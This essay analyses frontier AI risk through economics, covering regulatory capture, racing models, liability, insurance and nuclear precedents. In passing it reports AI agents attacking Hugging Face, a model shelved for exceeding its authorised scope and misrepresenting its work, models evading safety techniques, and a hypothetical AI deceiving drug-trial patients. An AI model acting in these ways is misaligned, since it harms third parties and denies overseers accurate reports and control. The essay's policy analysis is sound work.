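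Limits on moving between regulator and industry are harder to get right. Two of Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who became a co-founder of the developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. A ban on such moves would prevent some abuses, but it would also put people off government work. If a scientist earns $150,000 at an agency and a developer would pay her $600,000, a two-year ban costs her up to $900,000. Governments often limit these bans to the companies an official supervised, but in frontier AI those could be nearly all the companies that want her skills. The government may be better off paying her for part of the waiting period than having her turn down the agency job.

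Ball asks why people who distrust monopolies everywhere else accept one in regulation. Having several overseers makes capture harder if they all examine the same developer and the developer doesn't choose them. If a lobby has a 30% chance of capturing each of three overseers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 2.7% chance of capturing all three. The chances won't be fully independent, because the same lobbyists visit everyone, but capturing all three is still harder than capturing one. If each overseer can block a release, however, having several makes capture easier. A profession that fears AI then needs to capture only one of the three, and has a 66% chance of doing so. Governments would do better to let several bodies test a model and publish their findings, and give the power to stop its release to one agency that must respond to those findings in public.

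## Does the market price AI risk too low?

Giving an agency the power to block AI releases is worth the risk of regulatory capture only if developers would otherwise release systems they shouldn't. Economists would expect this if developers bear only part of the harm that their risk-taking causes. Supporters of minimal intervention answer that the market already discourages recklessness, because a reckless company loses customers, investors and lenders.

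### A risk that is missing from the price

Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans a training run that will earn it $2 billion. The run has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, nearly all of it to other people. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would be $8 billion better off without the run. But the company can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, and it expects to come out $1.5 billion ahead.

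Now suppose a $1 billion precaution would halve the risk. On average, it would save $5 billion across society, but only $0.25 billion of that would go to the company, so the company doesn't buy it.

In this example, even an investor who knew every fact about the run would pay more for the shares if the company skipped the precaution. "The market prices AI risk too low" can therefore mean two things. Investors may underestimate what an accident would cost the company, in which case anyone who knows better can profit by betting against the shares. Or investors may be right about the company's losses, but the share price leaves out everyone else's. Traders can't profit from correcting that omission, so it can last however well investors judge the risk.

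### Why a company may skip the precaution

A company rich enough to pay the whole $1 trillion, in a country whose courts would make it pay, would value the precaution at $5 billion and buy it. Each of the changes below isolates one cause and would be enough by itself to stop the purchase.

| Cause | What changes | Value of the precaution to the company | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality | Courts make the company pay for only a tenth of the harm. | $0.5bn | $1bn |
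| Judgment-proofness | The company is worth only $50bn. | $0.25bn | $1bn |
| Racing | The precaution causes a delay, and rivals take $5bn of the company's profits. | $5bn | $6bn |
| Research that benefits rivals | The precaution is a research project that costs $15bn and halves the risk for five such companies. | $5bn | $15bn |
| Expected rescue | Shareholders expect the government to pay nine-tenths of the bill. | $0.5bn | $1bn |
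| Overconfidence | The company thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1%. | $0.5bn | $1bn |

Externalities are easy to confuse with judgment-proofness, which means being too poor to pay the damages a court awards. Even a rich company can escape paying for harm if nobody can trace the harm to it. Hugging Face had to clean up after an attack by another company's agents, regardless of whether that company could afford to pay for the damage.

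Judgment-proofness has become less important as developers have grown. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its shareholders could therefore lose more than the $1 trillion in the example. But victims could never collect that much, because most of a company's market value comes from expected future profits, which a disaster would destroy. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which takes the figure from the company's prospectus. A large company may thus have good reason to avoid a $1 trillion accident and still be unable to compensate the victims. For a much larger catastrophe, even its shareholders' losses would be too small a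 deterrent.

In the racing example, rivals earn the $5 billion that the company loses, so the precaution costs the company $6 billion but costs society only $1 billion. The research project has a similar problem, since it is worth $25 billion to the five companies together but only $5 billion to the one that pays for it. Anthropic tells investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety. That could be too little, but nobody knows what the right share is.

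Overconfidence doesn't explain Anthropic's behaviour very well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Someone who gives those odds and keeps building powerful AI probably thinks that stopping alone wouldn't help.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its speed is its ability minus its care. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its care. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 thinks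 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's ability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a level of care s, the follower can overtake only by reducing its own care to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will overtake if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't afford to be more careful than

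s = Δ / e

or 1, if Δ/e is more than 1. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1, it chooses a care of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution. The most dangerous race is therefore a close one between teams that hate to lose.

An AI race can become more dangerous when the teams know how capable they each are. Suppose the abilities of two teams with an enmity of 1 are spread evenly over a range one unit wide. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both abilities, the chance averages 67%, because teams that know they are nearly level take almost no precautions. This is a reason to be careful about publishing how capable each developer's unreleased models are. It doesn't apply to publishing whether a developer's safeguards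 work, since teams in this race model can't hide how careful they are.

The result depends on the assumption that being careful slows a team down. If customers refuse to buy an AI that breaks things, a developer may have to make its product safe to win. The model also gives everything to one winner, but OpenAI and Anthropic each have billions of dollars in revenue. A developer that finishes second this year can also finish first next year.

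Anthropic nevertheless behaves much as the model predicts. Its willingness to pause now depends on having a significant lead (Δ in the formula). Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use its models to build better ones.

### Four market mechanisms and a formula

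Some people think better information would let markets correct much of this. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe four mechanisms. Insurers charge riskier customers more. Auditors check a company's claims and certify the accurate ones. Large customers write safety standards into their purchasing terms (governance by procurement). Investors examine a company's risks before funding it (due diligence). Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures so that all four groups can compare developers, but they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

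Some writers describe uncertainty about AI risk as a market failure, largely because it discourages businesses from buying AI. Some AI providers have responded by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. Here the market has moved a risk back to the company that created it. But an indemnity, like any other contract term, doesn't protect people outside the contract.

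Tomei and colleagues measure the attraction of an AI investment by its risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the average financial return and σ(X) is its standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. λ represents how much the investor dislikes that variation. Tomei and colleagues think λ is too low during periods of hype, so investors accept risks they would normally refuse.

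For the $50 billion company, E(X) is $1.5 billion and σ(X) is about $5 billion. With a λ of 0.1, the run has a risk-adjusted value of about $1 billion, so the company goes ahead. The precaution reduces E(X) to $0.75 billion and σ(X) to about $3.5 billion, which lowers the risk-adjusted value to $0.4 billion. The company would prefer the precaution only if λ were above 0.52, but once λ is above 0.3 the run isn't worth doing even without the precaution, and the company cancels it. A company that considers only its own risk may therefore cancel the run, but it will never take the precaution and go ahead.

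If E(X) includes the harm to other people, it is −$8 billion, and even a risk-neutral investor would reject the run. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) reflects private returns and omits externalities unless someone explicitly adds them. The formula gives investors no reason to do so.

Some investors do have a reason to want the precaution. A pension fund that owns a slice of every large company would lose money if one company's AI accident damaged the others. If $400 billion of the $1 trillion fell on other companies in the fund's portfolio, the precaution would save those companies $2 billion on average, and the fund would want the developer to spend the $1 billion. It would be harder for the fund to make the developer do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so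 other shareholders can't outvote them. That could also make Anthropic safer, since the founders are free to pay for precautions that investors would refuse. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed the danger to buyers of its shares. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques.

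But *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) points out that the filing treats these harms as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of 103 AI risks and who bore their costs, wants the company to publish a second document on risks to the public. This is reasonable, though a prospectus is meant to tell investors about their own risks, and the pricing example would lead us to expect the omission.

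Investors bought the shares eagerly. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, and that the price closed at $97.17 on the first day. We can't tell from the price whether buyers thought the warnings were exaggerated, or believed them and decided that the possible profits were worth the risk or that the worst losses would fall on somebody else.

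The risk of human extinction is particularly hard to see in a share price. As thezvi notes, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that outcome, even if she thinks it quite likely.

Interest rates provide better evidence. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect to die soon, or to become much richer, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest rates. In a simple version of the theory, an extra 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to inflation-adjusted interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took the low rates at the time as a sign that markets expected neither extinction nor explosive growth from AI. Bond yields have since risen, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF)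 attributes this mostly to energy prices, and also to heavy government debt, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Even if AI were responsible, the rise wouldn't show whether savers expected a disaster or a boom.

### How prices react to bad news

AI shares fall quickly on bad news about revenue. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was around $50 billion, not the $70 billion previously indicated. Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% and shares in the memory-chip maker Micron fell 4.8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits AI Roundup*. In December, after a report that OpenAI's growth had stalled, shares in its backer SoftBank fell as much as 10% (Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*).

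These reactions suggest that investors care about revenue, but they are poor evidence that investors ignore safety. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so the July attack had no direct effect on a share price. Chipmakers lose sales when OpenAI grows slowly, but they don't have to pay when its agents break into something.

A sensible market reaction to a safety incident could also be too small to notice. Suppose an incident raises investors' estimate of a $1 trillion company's chance of a ruinous accident from 1% to 1.5%. Its value should fall by $5 billion, or 0.5%. Nobody could pick out that fall on a day when AI shares move by 3% for other reasons.

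Credit markets show more clearly what worries lenders. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to repay. On 25 November, insuring $1 million of debt from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, cost $131,400 a year, according to the German article *KI-Schulden* (2026). Under one model, that price implies a 68% chance of default. The same insurance cost $35,600 for the cloud company Oracle and, a few days earlier, $9,370 for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

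CoreWeave's insurance cost 14 times as much as Alphabet's, although Alphabet trains frontier models and CoreWeave mainly supplies computing power. Lenders were evidently pricing debt rather than the danger of AI models. They may be right, since a lender loses nothing when an AI system harms a third party unless the borrower has to pay.

### Circular financing and rescues

In October 2026, the IMF examined circular deals, one source of the lenders' worries. Radio Generation's *IMF warns AI investment correction, debt and cyberattacks could destabilise markets* (2026) reports that the IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023, with about $300 billion in equity investments and $650 billion in debt. In return, AI companies promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue.

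In a circular deal, a supplier finances its own customer. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of extra sales and the developer has a bigger data centre, so both look like better borrowers. But no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the developer never finds customers, the chipmaker loses its investment and its future sales, and lenders who relied on those sales may lose money too.

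The IMF has become more worried about the AI boom. In October 2025 its chief economist said that companies were funding the boom mainly with equity, so a fall in prices need not spread through the financial system, according to Realtid's *IMF*. *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that a year later the IMF proposed limits on borrowing and on banks' exposure to the industry.

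This is a financial risk, and a poor measure of how safe the models are, because a data centre can go bankrupt without its AI hurting anyone and a dangerous model can be very profitable. The IMF's limits could make a crash less damaging without making any model safer.

Financial commitments can still affect how careful a company is. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, found that Anthropic had agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years and can't cancel most of these deals. That is roughly $4–5 billion a month, whether or not it uses the chips. During a pause in training, it could use some of the chips to serve more customers, but a long pause would be expensive.

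Borrowers and lenders may also take more risk if they expect the government to rescue them, which is a form of moral hazard. Daniel Horowitz, a conservative podcast host, argues that Washington is drifting towards a bailout of the AI industry by treating every financing problem as a matter of national security. Lenders pay 13% a year to insure CoreWeave's debt, which suggests that they aren't confident of a rescue. Alphabet's debt is cheap to insure, but that doesn't show whether lenders expect the government to rescue larger companies, because Alphabet has about $265 billion in cash and securities and may never need help.

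A rescue also makes shareholders careless only if it protects them. When the American government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company, so creditors did much better than shareholders. A developer's owners would have little reason to welcome a similar rescue after an AI accident.

### The case for trusting the price

Customers do punish some safety failures. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authorised scope and was more likely than its predecessors to misrepresent what it had done, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The decision was probably costly, since Anthropic launched a competing model the day it became known. But few businesses would want an agent that lied to them, and releasing Astra could have cost OpenAI more. Anthropic also uses its reputation for safety to attract business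 customers.

Evidence from other industries suggests that reputation disciplines companies much more effectively when the victims are their customers. Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993) that companies accused of fraud lost far more market value than fines and legal costs could explain, apparently because customers and other partners stopped trusting them. With Eric Wehrly, they studied pollution in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) and found that polluters' losses in market value were about the size of their legal penalties, so reputation added little. Customers may disapprove of pollution but keep buying the product if the pollution doesn't harm them.

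The market should be fairly good at preventing AI from harming its users, such as by deleting their files, but much worse at preventing harm to other people, such as when a model helps a criminal attack a hospital. Market discipline is also weaker if the public blames all developers for one company's accident, as Anthropic warned investors it might, because the careless company then bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

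A better argument for trusting the price is that it leaves out benefits as well as harms. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. Suppose the company in the example keeps 10% of the value of its training run. Other people then gain $18 billion, and the run is worth $10 billion to society even after the expected loss. If the government charged the company for the harm but ignored the benefits to other people, it would stop a run that benefits society overall.

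The precaution would still be worth buying, because it costs $1 billion and saves $5 billion however large the benefits are. Large benefits are a good reason to let developers build, but they count against the precaution only if it causes a long delay. If the delay cost the public more than $4 billion in lost benefits, society would be better off without the precaution.

Rules can also cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose ten companies each plan a run worth $2 billion, ignoring any benefits to outsiders, and only one carries the 1% risk. Banning all ten would sacrifice nine harmless runs worth $18 billion to avoid a net loss of $8 billion. Requiring the precaution for all ten would cost $10 billion and save $5 billion. But if a reliable test cost $0.2 billion per run, the regulator could test all ten for $2 billion and require the precaution only for the dangerous one, spending $3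 billion in total to save $5 billion.

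## Can liability and insurance correct the price?

A regulator who tests every risky training run has to choose the tests and pay for them. Liability law leaves both to developers. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to find out how dangerous its models are, and to buy any precaution that costs less than it saves in damages. Insurance might extend this incentive to harm that the company couldn't pay for by itself.

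### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand treated a precaution as reasonable if it cost less than the harm it prevented on average. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

In the trillion-dollar example, a training run earns $2 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that chance. A company rich enough to pay for the harm in full would buy the precaution under either rule. Under negligence it then owes nothing, so it expects to make $1 billion and goes ahead, even though the run still does $5 billion of harm on average. Under strict liability it expects to lose $4 billion and cancels the run. Strict liability therefore affects how much dangerous work companies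 do as well as how carefully they do it. This isn't always good. If the run were worth $18 billion to other people, cancelling it would cost society $14 billion.

Judges seldom apply the Hand formula. They mostly compare a company's conduct with its industry's best practices, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. If every developer skips a precaution, a court may decide that skipping it was reasonable. This is a serious weakness in AI, which has few settled practices.

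Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability instead. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* sets out his proposal and compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Courts already treat both as abnormally dangerous and hold people strictly liable for the resulting harm.

Mark Geistfeld objects to broad strict liability in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, according to an abstract on LexBlog. Many victims already have health insurance. If companies must also insure against the same injuries, customers could pay more for the extra cover, through higher prices, than the improvement in safety is worth. The objection is strong for ordinary injuries but weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the victims' insurers.

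Contracts limit liability too. American software companies disclaim it in their terms of service, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that courts still accept this, although they threw out similar disclaimers for physical products. But these disclaimers don't bind people who never agreed to them.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software without proof of negligence. But it compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't claim compensation under it. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate directive on AI liability, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

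### When lawsuits work better than rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should rely on rules set beforehand. He identified four considerations, which favor lawsuits for some AI harms and rules for others.

| Consideration | Liability is better if | An agent deletes a customer's files | A model helps someone start a pandemic |
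|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risk better than regulators do. | The developer knows more. | The developer knows the model, but government scientists may know more about the pathogen. |
| Ability to pay | The injurer can pay for all the harm. | It can. | It can't. |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can find the injurer and prove their case. | They usually can, unless a contract stops them. | They may never learn that the attacker used a model. |
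| Administrative cost | Hearing a few cases costs less than checking everyone. | Courts hear only the disputes that customers can't settle. | Millions of victims would have claims. |

Shavell concluded that many risks call for both liability and regulation. For AI, the strongest argument for liability is that developers know more than officials. But that knowledge doesn't help much if developers have too little at stake to use it.

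### Charging for near misses

A court can't collect full damages from a company that a disaster has bankrupted. Weil therefore proposes that courts charge the company earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial tricks or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer can compensate the patients. But a more capable system with the same tendency to deceive could do far more harm, and Weil wants the developer to pay for taking that risk.

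In the trillion-dollar example, if the company is worth only $50 billion, other people bear $9.5 billion of the expected harm. Suppose the same flaw has a 20% chance of causing a small accident first. If a court would charge the company $47.5 billion for that accident, its expected payment rises by that same $9.5 billion (0.2 × 47.5). A precaution that halves both risks now saves the company about $5 billion, so it spends the $1 billion the precaution costs.

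This works only if small accidents are much more common than disasters. If the chance of a small accident were 5%, the award would have to be $190 billion, which the company couldn't pay. The company might also prevent the small accidents without preventing the disaster, for instance by training a model not to deceive patients in drug trials without stopping it from deceiving people elsewhere. A very large penalty for small accidents also gives companies a strong reason to hide them.

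The court also has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If it thinks the chance was 0.1% instead of 1%, the award falls from $47.5 billion to $4.75 billion. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, a court would have had to judge how likely the same behaviour was to shut down a hospital or a power grid.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the small accident did $100 million of harm, Weil's award would be 475 times the compensation. California and New York also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so insurance there couldn't cover an award that a developer couldn't afford. Congress could create a separate charge for near misses, but setting it would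 still require an estimate of the odds.

### How an insurer can act as an overseer

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect companies, charge careful ones less, and require safeguards before it sells a policy. It can also make the company pay the first part of any loss (a deductible), exclude some dangers from coverage, and refuse a claim if the company broke the terms. But an insured company loses less from an accident, so it may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard.

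Liability and insurance can work. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. When Michigan closed the public fund that had paid for clean-ups, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. This reduced the frequency of leaks by more than 20%. But an insurer can judge a tank's risk fairly well from its age and construction, and no equally simple facts are available about an AI model.

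Insurance also depends on liability. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they impose. An insurer won't reward a company for preventing harm that neither of them would have to pay for.

Suppose the law makes the $50 billion company insure the first $500 billion of harm from its training run. The fair premium is 1% of that, or $5 billion. The precaution costs $1 billion and reduces the premium to $2.5 billion, so it now pays for itself. The insurer doesn't have to price the precaution exactly, since a discount of $1 billion would be enough. But the company would then spend $3.5 billion on insurance and the precaution for a run that earns $2 billion, so it would go ahead only if it could make the run more profitable.

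Nobody could supply that much cover. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most $20 billion, by combining several of the largest policies on the market. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of capital to cover all their claims, including those from hurricanes, fires and car crashes, and a single policy of the size needed would put nearly half of it at risk. The table shows how the incentive shrinks as the amount of cover falls. The total saving includes the $0.25 billion the precaution saves the company on its own losses above the cover.

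| Cover | Fair premium without the precaution | Fair premium with it | Total saving | Is the $1bn precaution worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $20m | $10m | $0.26bn | No |
| $20bn | $200m | $100m | $0.35bn | No |
| $150bn | $1.5bn | $0.75bn | $1bn | It breaks even |
| $500bn | $5bn | $2.5bn | $2.75bn | Yes |

The company would need $150 billion of cover, more than seven times Trout's upper limit, for the discount to make the precaution worth buying. With less cover, the insurer would have to make the precaution a condition of the policy.

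### Trout's case for a mutual

Cristian Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that would benefit from more demand for AI insurance. He says he finished his research before joining and that AIUC didn't fund it.

Trout asks when insurance reduces harm overall, which he calls a "net regulatory effect". It does so only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard the policy creates. If companies already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make them less careful. So he first looks for reasons why they take too little, such as racing, overconfidence, and the fact that their safety research also benefits rivals. He finds the most room for improvement in preventing catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for many faults in the products they use.

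He then asks whether insurers would actually make that improvement, which depends on four things:

- The policyholder matters because an insurer can study a few large companies much more closely than thousands of small ones.
- The type of risk matters because insurers learn little from harm that takes decades to appear, as with asbestos. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones.
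- The type of insurer matters because specialists know the industry better. Trout finds the best record among mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders.
- The structure of the insurance market matters because competitors can copy a successful safety programme and take the clients. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made this objection in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), although they accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses.

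Trout also prefers strict liability, because under negligence an insurer can sometimes save more by paying for good lawyers than by making its client safer.

He argues that a law making every AI business buy $100 million of cover would therefore achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, sell cheap policies and wait to see what claims came in. The largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent and can't easily restrain it.

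Trout would instead require only frontier developers to carry insurance, at least $2 billion of it, against specified catastrophes such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. The law would ban captives (insurers owned by the company they cover) and require a financially strong insurer. Trout's contacts in the industry expected to charge 6–10% of the amount insured for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and he doubts that anyone would sell much more than $500 million. He hopes developers would respond by forming a mutual insurer, which they would own jointly. If they didn't, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association.

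In the trillion-dollar example, $2 billion of cover would reduce the premium by only $10 million, so the mutual would need another reason to insist on the $1 billion precaution. Trout offers one when he argues that a serious accident at one developer would damage the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant damaged nuclear power. If a disaster destroyed $300 billion of the other members' value, the precaution would save them $1.5 billion on average, so they would want it because it saves them more than it costs.

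The mutual's members might also agree on lax standards that suit all of them. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) answers that no single policyholder would control the board. That protects against one reckless member, but not against five that all want to move fast. A mutual would at least lose money if its inspectors missed something, unlike the auditors whom polluters hired in Gujarat. The government could improve this by giving outsiders some seats on the board.

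One of Trout's premises is already out of date. In 2025 he thought a $20 billion bill might bankrupt Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, but Anthropic could now pay it from cash. For losses insurers can cover, the case for making the largest developers buy insurance therefore depends much more on insurance improving oversight than on the developers being unable to pay.

### The lessons of cyber insurance

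*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) is much more pessimistic, because insurers have sold policies against hacking for over two decades without doing much to reduce it. Companies hid most incidents, so insurers had poor data. Attackers also changed their methods. After an unexpected surge in ransomware (attacks that lock files until the victim pays) in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

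Cyber insurers mostly judged a client's security by a long questionnaire, which missed important details about its defences. An insurer that demanded a proper inspection risked losing the client to one that didn't. Premiums therefore depended mainly on a company's revenue and industry, and better security often earned no discount. Insurers also had little evidence about which safeguards worked best. After an attack, some of the lawyers they supplied discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case a plaintiff used the record in court. This reduced what the insurer had to pay, but it also made later attacks harder to prevent.

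Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. A victim of malware may never find out that a model helped write it, and one flaw in a popular model could hurt thousands of insured businesses on the same day. They would rather make companies report incidents, though they admit that regulators also struggle to decide which safeguards to require.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously and require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity as well as a password. Testers can also attack an AI model cheaply before an insurer covers it, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. He adds that cyber insurers coped with the worst attacks. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone caused $3 billion of insured losses, they paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims.

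That figure shows that insurers priced cyber policies profitably, partly by excluding catastrophes, but not that their clients became harder to hack. Trout accepts that insurers may price a whole market well and a single company poorly, but thinks crude premiums would still slow a reckless industry. In the example, an insurer that charged $5 billion with or without the precaution would stop the run. But if the run earned $10 billion, the company would pay the premium and proceed without the precaution.

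### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is Trout's best example. In the 1950s American utilities hesitated to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 directed liability to plant operators, made them buy insurance, capped what they could owe and promised government money for claims above the private cover. Insurers pooled their capital to provide that private cover.

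The government has since replaced most of its promise with a levy on the nuclear industry. Each site has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to roughly $158 million per reactor, which raises the total to around $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in its competitors' safety. If damages exceeded that total, Congress would decide whether and how to pay.

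The pool has engineers inspect plants and charges more for those they rate as riskier. Its early estimates of risk were also better than the government's. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated one every 20,000 years. Later accident data were much closer to the insurers' figure.

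American plants have since become much safer, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But federal regulators also had inspectors at these plants and the power to close them, so the record shows that insurance can work alongside strong regulation but doesn't show that insurance could replace regulation.

The cap also leaves the worst accidents mostly uninsured. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at over 20 trillion yen, well above $100 billion and many times the American total. If five AI developers together had to raise $15 billion after an accident, each would owe $3 billion. Most of the leading developers could pay that, but the $15 billion would cover only 1.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

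*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI, in which developers alone would be strictly liable up to a limit. It would apply to catastrophes and to near misses, which Weil is also interested in. Making one party responsible simplifies lawsuits and concentrates the available insurance. But a hospital would then have less reason to be careful when connecting a model to its equipment, because the developer would pay.

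### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

Most businesses that use AI rely on insurance policies that don't mention it. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risks are "silent" in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest removes cover for AI-related bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy.

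Some insurers go further. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". This wording could cover predictive text, and courts interpret ambiguous exclusions in the customer's favour. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked their policies. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step".

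A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover against a model's errors. From 1 January 2027, Cowbell will insure small and medium-sized American businesses against AI agents that exceed their authority or expose data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Insurers often test a model before covering it, so even a small policy can bring some outside scrutiny.

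The largest developers want billions of dollars of cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Reaching even the $20 billion that Trout considers the limit would take 400 policies the size of Munich Re's.

Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants policies that make insurance speed up AI adoption instead of slowing it. That may suit a shop with a customer-service chatbot. But insurance makes frontier developers safer by restraining them, and free government cover would remove that restraint.

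None of the main AI laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois appears to make frontier developers insure against catastrophe. California does require companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages.

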